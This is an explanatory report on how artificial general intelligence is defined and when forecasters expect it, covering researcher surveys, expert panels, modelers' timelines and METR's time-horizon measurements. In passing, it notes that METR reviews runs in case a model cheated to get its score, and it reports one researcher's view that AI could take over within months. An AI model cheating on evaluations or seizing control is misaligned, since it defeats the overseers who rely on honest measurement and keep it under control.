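# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and whether human knowledge work can keep pace

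## What counts as artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. In the 1990s, a lean period for the field, a small community of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines used the phrase for their work. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how business leaders later took over the phrase and how its meaning changed. Forecasters now predict when AGI will arrive, but they use different thresholds for what counts as AGI.

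Two forecasts from the spring of 2026 are more than 20 years apart, but they are for different kinds of AI. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, for an automated coder. This means AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A few weeks later, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, gave 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk occupation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

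Definitions do not explain the whole gap, though. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arguably a higher bar than the panel's, and Kokotajlo's median for that works out at roughly mid-2029. The two groups therefore also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, similarly finds that definitions cause some of the disagreement across the field, but that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

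### Some terms from AI development

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. Developers train such a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word of a text well. Inference means running the model to answer a request. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. Developers also train models on checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem, and a program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on code the model wrote. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a computer.

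A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with each other and with people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI is improving faster than the benchmarks used to measure it, and that doubts about their reliability are growing.

### The milestones, from narrow to broad

The automated coder is the narrowest of the common milestones because it concerns one line of work. AGI extends to non-physical work in general. Some definitions also require the AI to complete long projects. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses the term AGI for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months.

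Milestones beyond AGI don't fall in a single order, because a milestone can become harder by requiring more skill or by covering more kinds of work. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

| Milestone | Work covered | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Software engineering at a leading AI company | The company would sooner lose all its human engineers than the AI |
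| AGI | Most or all non-physical work | At least as good as skilled people |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Much better than the best humans |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, physical ones included | Unaided machines do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Machines could do it better and more cheaply than people |

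Superintelligence requires more skill than AGI. Two milestones from surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, require more breadth than AGI and add a condition on cost. It is unclear which of the two is harder. Survey respondents expect full automation decades after HLMI, but occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

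Even specialists define these terms differently. In an older survey, HLMI meant machines that match or beat a typical person in most professions, a far lower bar than doing so in every task. Sarma and colleagues cite both definitions. They also say full automation of labor requires economic deployment, whereas the survey question is about what machines could do, whether or not any employer has adopted them.

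### Two tests in full

The LEAP definition is among the most exact in use. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison uses professionals' performance in 2025, so any later improvement from using AI does not raise the standard. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

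The test does not require robotics, so a system that cannot carry a box could still pass. The cost limit is loose, since an AI accountant at four times a human accountant's price would qualify, even though many firms would have no reason to buy it. The definition also sets no limit on how badly the system may fail on the remaining tenth of tasks, which in some jobs are the most important ones. The system has to be on sale, but nobody has to be using it. The panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, rather than the year it first exists.

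Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, takes a different approach. Its question, which Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August of that year, asks for one unified system that meets four conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists them:

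1. The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask the machine exchange text, images and audio with it.
2. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
3. It scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
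4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

The question resolves on a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee consisting of the question's author and two AI experts.

This definition includes robotics but leaves out cost, reliability and use. A system can meet the Turing test and model car conditions with one successful demonstration, whatever it cost and however many earlier attempts failed. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, argues that the definition is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags behind, so the model car condition could delay the date until long after AI can do remote office jobs. It is too lax because none of the conditions involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could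 satisfy all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Forecasts depend a good deal on the wording. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected this system in 2033 and a "weakly general" one, the subject of a separate question, in 2027.

### What a date can refer to

Even with a fixed threshold, a date for AGI can refer to any of three events that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is capability, when some system reaches the threshold, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people have built that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is social change, which begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labor markets or national security.

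The first gap, between the models a company has and those the public can use, is already visible. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from an internal model that the public could not use. OpenAI formalized and checked the proof with GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model it had just released.

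Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the social change. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both can be right. The LEAP test falls between capability and deployment, since the system must be for sale. "Transformative AI", another common target, refers only to the third event, social change, because it was originally defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

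### Reading a forecast as a distribution

Serious forecasters spread their probability for AGI's arrival over many years, and the date in a headline is one number taken from that distribution. A hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 can serve as an example.

| Period | Chance that the event falls in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
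| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 6% | 25% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% (5% a year) | 50% |
| 2036–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| 2051–2080 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2080, or never | 10% | – |

The forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event comes by the end of 2028 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by the end of 2035 (the median) and a 90% chance by the end of 2080 (the 90th percentile). The most likely single year is 2029, at 9%, yet the forecaster thinks it 81% likely that 2029 will end without the event. A newspaper could truthfully report this same forecast as "most likely in 2029", "a 25% chance by 2030" or "as likely as not by 2035".

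The dates differ because the forecast has a long right tail. AGI can't arrive before today but could be delayed by decades, so probability is concentrated in the near years and thins out later. The median is also insensitive to much of the tail. If the forecaster moved ten percentage points of probability from 2036–2050 to "never", the median would stay at 2035, even though the forecaster had become much more skeptical.

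Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median has produced errors. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, depicts AI overtaking humans in 2027. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still roughly the most likely year. When the group revised its forecasts, the *Washington Post* compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that this comparison overstates the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

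Forecasts also depend on the conditions attached to them. LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance overall. The same calculation gives about 60% by 2065, so the experts' unconditional median lies between those years. These figures are rough because they combine medians taken across a panel. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said that its dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, and admitted that it had not made this clear before. Anyone who expects regulation to slow progress would therefore expect AGI later than those dates.

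### Is it already here?

Several prominent people say AGI has arrived, but they define it differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made a similar argument in 2023, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their definition requires generality but no particular level of skill. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, uses GPT-6 Astra and finds that it is faster than he is at things he could do anyway, but lacks a creative spark.

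*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment by four academics published in *Nature* in February 2026, concludes that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The comment's opening takes its standard from Alan Turing: flexible, general competence of the kind that would let a machine pass as human. Its evidence begins with a language model's performance in March 2025. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, finds mistakes in some of the argument's details and objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The objection has force because a machine can be intelligent in a general way, as most people are, and still fall well short of replacing skilled professionals, which is what most of the forecasts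 are about.

The models of 2025 score lower under a different kind of definition. Sarma and colleagues describe a scale by Hendrycks and others that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory.

The most prominent claims that AGI had arrived came with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Brockman did not base his claim on it. Asked whether this was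 a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called it a marketing term.

Much of the evidence behind the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026),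 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the benchmark captures one part of intelligence and predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no score can establish the claim without a stable definition of AGI.

Johnson is right about "AGI" in the abstract, but less so about particular thresholds. The LEAP test is specific enough that a system can fail it, and none of Astra's results show that it passes. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. No benchmark in the set covers every non-physical occupation. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, answered Huang with another such test. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier listed ten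 very different tasks, and they would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

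## When do forecasters expect it?

Median forecasts for these milestones run from 2027 to 2116. The earliest come from people who build numerical models of AI progress, and the latest come from surveys of AI researchers. Forecasts from expert panels and forecasting websites fall in between. The research project AI Impacts has run the surveys since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

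The modelers belong to the AI Futures Project. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an automated coder would arrive. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

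| Who | When | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,714 answers) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers (774 answers) | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | – |
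| Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | One system that meets four conditions | 2033 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070 |
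| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | – |

Some of these forecasts are much older than others. The researchers answered three years ago. The LEAP panel finished in May 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra came out and before the METR report that led the modelers to revise their forecasts in November. The forecasts at the top and bottom of the table differ partly because the people at the bottom had more recent evidence.

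### AI researchers

In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals answered the AI Impacts survey. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT's release. The median for full automation of labor moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

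The respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as building a payment-processing website or folding laundry, and those dates moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date moved earlier by one year on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Tasks already expected within a decade have less room for a big shift. Even so, the 13-year drop looks more like a change in general outlook than the sum of many small reassessments.

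AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the most recent large-survey result, but researchers would probably give an earlier date today.

#### Why two similar questions gave answers 69 years apart

In all three rounds, the median date for full automation of occupations was more than sixty years later than the median date for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

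Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Before answering the occupations question, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about that job may well have led them to give later dates for automating all occupations. Also, only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could account for some extra delay, though hardly for 69 years.

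Answers to these questions depend heavily on how they are asked. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a set probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a set year. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same effect in the raw answers. The median respondent who was asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent who was asked directly about 20 years gave it 30%.

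The average also hides a split among respondents. Grace and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's three answers, then averaged the distributions into a single curve. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put the probability that full automation will be feasible by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and another put it near 100%. The median of 2116 therefore falls between the two groups, and few people in either would give it as their own forecast.

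Adamczewski's alternative pools the tasks and occupations questions and takes the median respondent, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median combines the answers better than the mean does. The range of opinion may be more useful, since the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

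According to Adamczewski, press and other accounts have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date. The statement "AI researchers expect it by 2047" therefore gives only the earlier of two very inconsistent dates. The surveys are decent evidence that researchers disagree widely and that, after 2022, they began to expect it sooner, but they are poor evidence for any particular year.

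### Panels and forecasting sites

LEAP surveys both experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events of all kinds. The superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts, in 2047 rather than 2050, and both groups gave an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert, assuming arrival this century, saw a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying that by the 80% chance of arrival this century gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years.

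The Metaculus date of 2033 is typical of prediction markets. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that these markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The Metaculus date may be 17 years earlier than LEAP's partly because its conditions are looser.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that half of its forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. The surveyed researchers gave 2047 for the same milestone, so this gap is harder to attribute to definitions. Epoch AI characterizes the forecasters as roughly "junior AI professionals" with views common in the AI safety community. They chose to take part in an AI forecasting exercise, and people who do that tend to think the subject is urgent.

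The same selection probably affects any list of well-known forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how the medians of 15 forecasters and groups changed between 2023 and April 2026. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chart's scale runs only from 2026 to 2046. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to publish two or more precise forecasts, and so does not appear.

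### The modelers

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the automated coder were about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles were about 40 years apart. Kokotajlo thought it 90% likely that the automated coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland thought it 90% likely by October 2070.

The two work from the same model, so their forecasts differ mostly because they trust it to different degrees. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Lifland moved the date later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model, and because a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Lifland had done the same with an earlier version and was glad of it, since that model's median of December 2028 for a similar milestone came to look too early. For similar reasons, Halstead put the chance by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

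Kokotajlo stayed close to the model. Three methods of estimating the date had given nearly the same answer, and events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which pointed to mid-2027. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes their agreement less impressive. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results first.

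### Company heads, their staff and the doubters

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about spring 2030. The most specific prediction came from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who the *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2025 had said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. OpenAI has since set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

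These executives have an interest in predicting early dates, because a belief that AGI is close helps them recruit and persuade investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing now in return for revenue later. But they also see their companies' models months before anyone else does. As the AI Futures Project sensibly argues, if nobody inside the companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be good evidence that it won't be, so the fact that some insiders do expect it should carry some weight.

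Anthropic's staff share the executives' optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the staff's views with those of American adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

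Self-interest and self-selection explain some of this, as people join an AI company partly because they believe in it. But the staff also report larger time savings from AI. 59% of those at Anthropic said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Anthropic's employees do work that AI is very good at, and they may be generalizing from it to everyone else's.

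Forecasters outside the companies also have interests. The AI Futures Project used its November post to call for an industry-wide pause, and a near date for AGI strengthens the case for one.

The most specific doubts come from anonymous survey respondents. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences for the chance that every occupation could be automated within 50 years. The median answer was 10%, and at least 15% of respondents answered zero. However, the survey took place when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

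### How the dates moved

Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts for AGI shifting over about five years from mid-century toward the near term. By April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031. The date had moved earlier partly because AI had done better than Lifland expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems.

Forecasts then moved later. Lifland's median went to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. It went to 2035 in November. Kokotajlo's median also moved later in this period. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one researcher's forecast moved later after OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer. The researcher had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually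 fast progress, but it hadn't. To the researcher, full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to require a large breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

In the same post, the researcher acknowledges a counterargument: the trend in time horizons had held up well during 2025. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes with a stated success rate.) A continued fast trend ought to make automation by 2033 more likely, even if automation by 2028 becomes less likely. The researcher judged this the weaker consideration.

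In early 2026 the forecasts changed direction again, moving earlier. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept up the faster trend. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months, down from an earlier estimate of 5.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the estimated time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. That last change was a judgment about how capable a model must be, not a new measurement, so a skeptic might reasonably give it less weight.

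The LEAP panel became more bullish at about the same time. Of the experts who answered both times, 38% said in the summer of 2025 that AI's most likely impact by 2040 was that of a "technology of the century", on the scale of electricity, and 53% said so in the later survey. The superforecasters moved further than the experts.

#### The November 2026 revision

The biggest jump came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing employees. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR combined many tests into a single score and estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for around 80% of the extra speed.

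Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. At the start of the year, Lifland's median forecast for that kind of AI was 2035.

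This is a lot to conclude from one report. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of 1.9 changed to values between 1.1 and 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be little acceleration to explain. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. The 80% is, as METR says, a guess. Under the model, the measured result had less than a 4% chance, so the measurement may be wrong as well as the model, but Lifland and colleagues focus mostly on what was wrong with the model.

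They have other grounds too. Several simple extrapolations, including one from Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these aren't independent of the report either, because they mostly concern the same company over the same months.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying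 about their own progress for months. One answer is that the only earlier source was the companies themselves, which had something to sell, and METR was the first outsider to look.

### What the disagreement is about

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions, but disagreements that seem to be about definitions are often about how fast AI will progress. Kokotajlo expects automated coders to speed up the research that leads to other abilities. In April 2026, changing the definition from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything therefore added only about a year to Kokotajlo's date. For someone who expects no such speedup, the same change could add decades, because each further ability would arrive at the ordinary pace.

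Forecasters also disagree because they have seen different evidence. METR saw data at Anthropic that the public can't see, and Anthropic's employees use models that nobody else has. The LEAP experts answered six months before the November revision, and their next forecasts will show whether the same news changes their dates as much. If it doesn't, the remaining gap will be hard to explain by a lack of information.

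Assumptions about speed probably matter most. When the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The panel's median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect 8 hours until 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take around three years. These medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily held both views, but as a group the panel expected the trend to continue for some months and then slow sharply.

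AI's time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 hours by early 2027 at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using that spring. Before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the experts had expected for December.

The speed of AI progress also depends on politics. The modelers' forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but the LEAP question doesn't, so its dates account for whatever regulation or conflict the panelists think likely.

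## How is a date worked out from a measured trend?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster picks a measure of AI ability and then needs three numbers: its value today, the time it takes to double, and the value that would amount to the milestone. If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ value today)

The log₂ term is the number of doublings between the two values. Going from 1 to 8, for instance, takes three.

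The AI Futures Project has estimated dates this way using trends in time horizons, uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work) and AI companies' revenue. Each has a different problem. Nobody knows which time horizon to use as the target or what today's uplift is, and revenue depends on much besides AI's ability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon to express AI ability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives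 less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

The AI then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR's staff review suspicious runs in case the model got its score by cheating. They then fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

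chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. For a 99% chance, the task would have to be about 30 seconds long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it is hard to design such short tasks and to time people on them.

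The 50% and 80% horizons are points on the same curve, so they aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) noted in January that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The improvement flattens the whole curve, even if the model does no worse on short tasks than before.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

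### Recent values and doubling times

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The first five readings below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test, which uses 228 tasks. The last comes from METR researcher Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

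| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

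GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours between the two versions of the test, mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every 196 days. METR gets a doubling time of 131 days using only models released since 2023, and 89 days using only those released since 2024, though the last figure is based on fewer models. The choice of tasks also matters. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

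### Extrapolating to a month or a year of work

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Suppose the best AI had a 50% horizon of 16 hours that month. The horizon would then have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, and 7 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

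| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 24 months: May 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| 4 months (trend since 2023) | 14 months: July 2027 | 28 months: September 2028 |
| 3 months (trend since 2024) | 10 months: March 2027 | 21 months: February 2028 |

All three trends come from METR's own data, but they give dates for the year-long task ranging from early 2028 to mid-2030. The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, a forecast based on that measurement alone could be off by about a year, even if the trend is right. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the newest models are the hardest to measure.

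### How much error the method can tolerate

METR has few long tasks. In the January version, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis therefore matter more as models approach the top of the range. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when only 14 tasks covered the critical range of lengths, solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models to do.

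The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Including failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that lowers every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on the chart down without changing its slope.

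An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Assigning stronger people to the harder tasks would cause such an error, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

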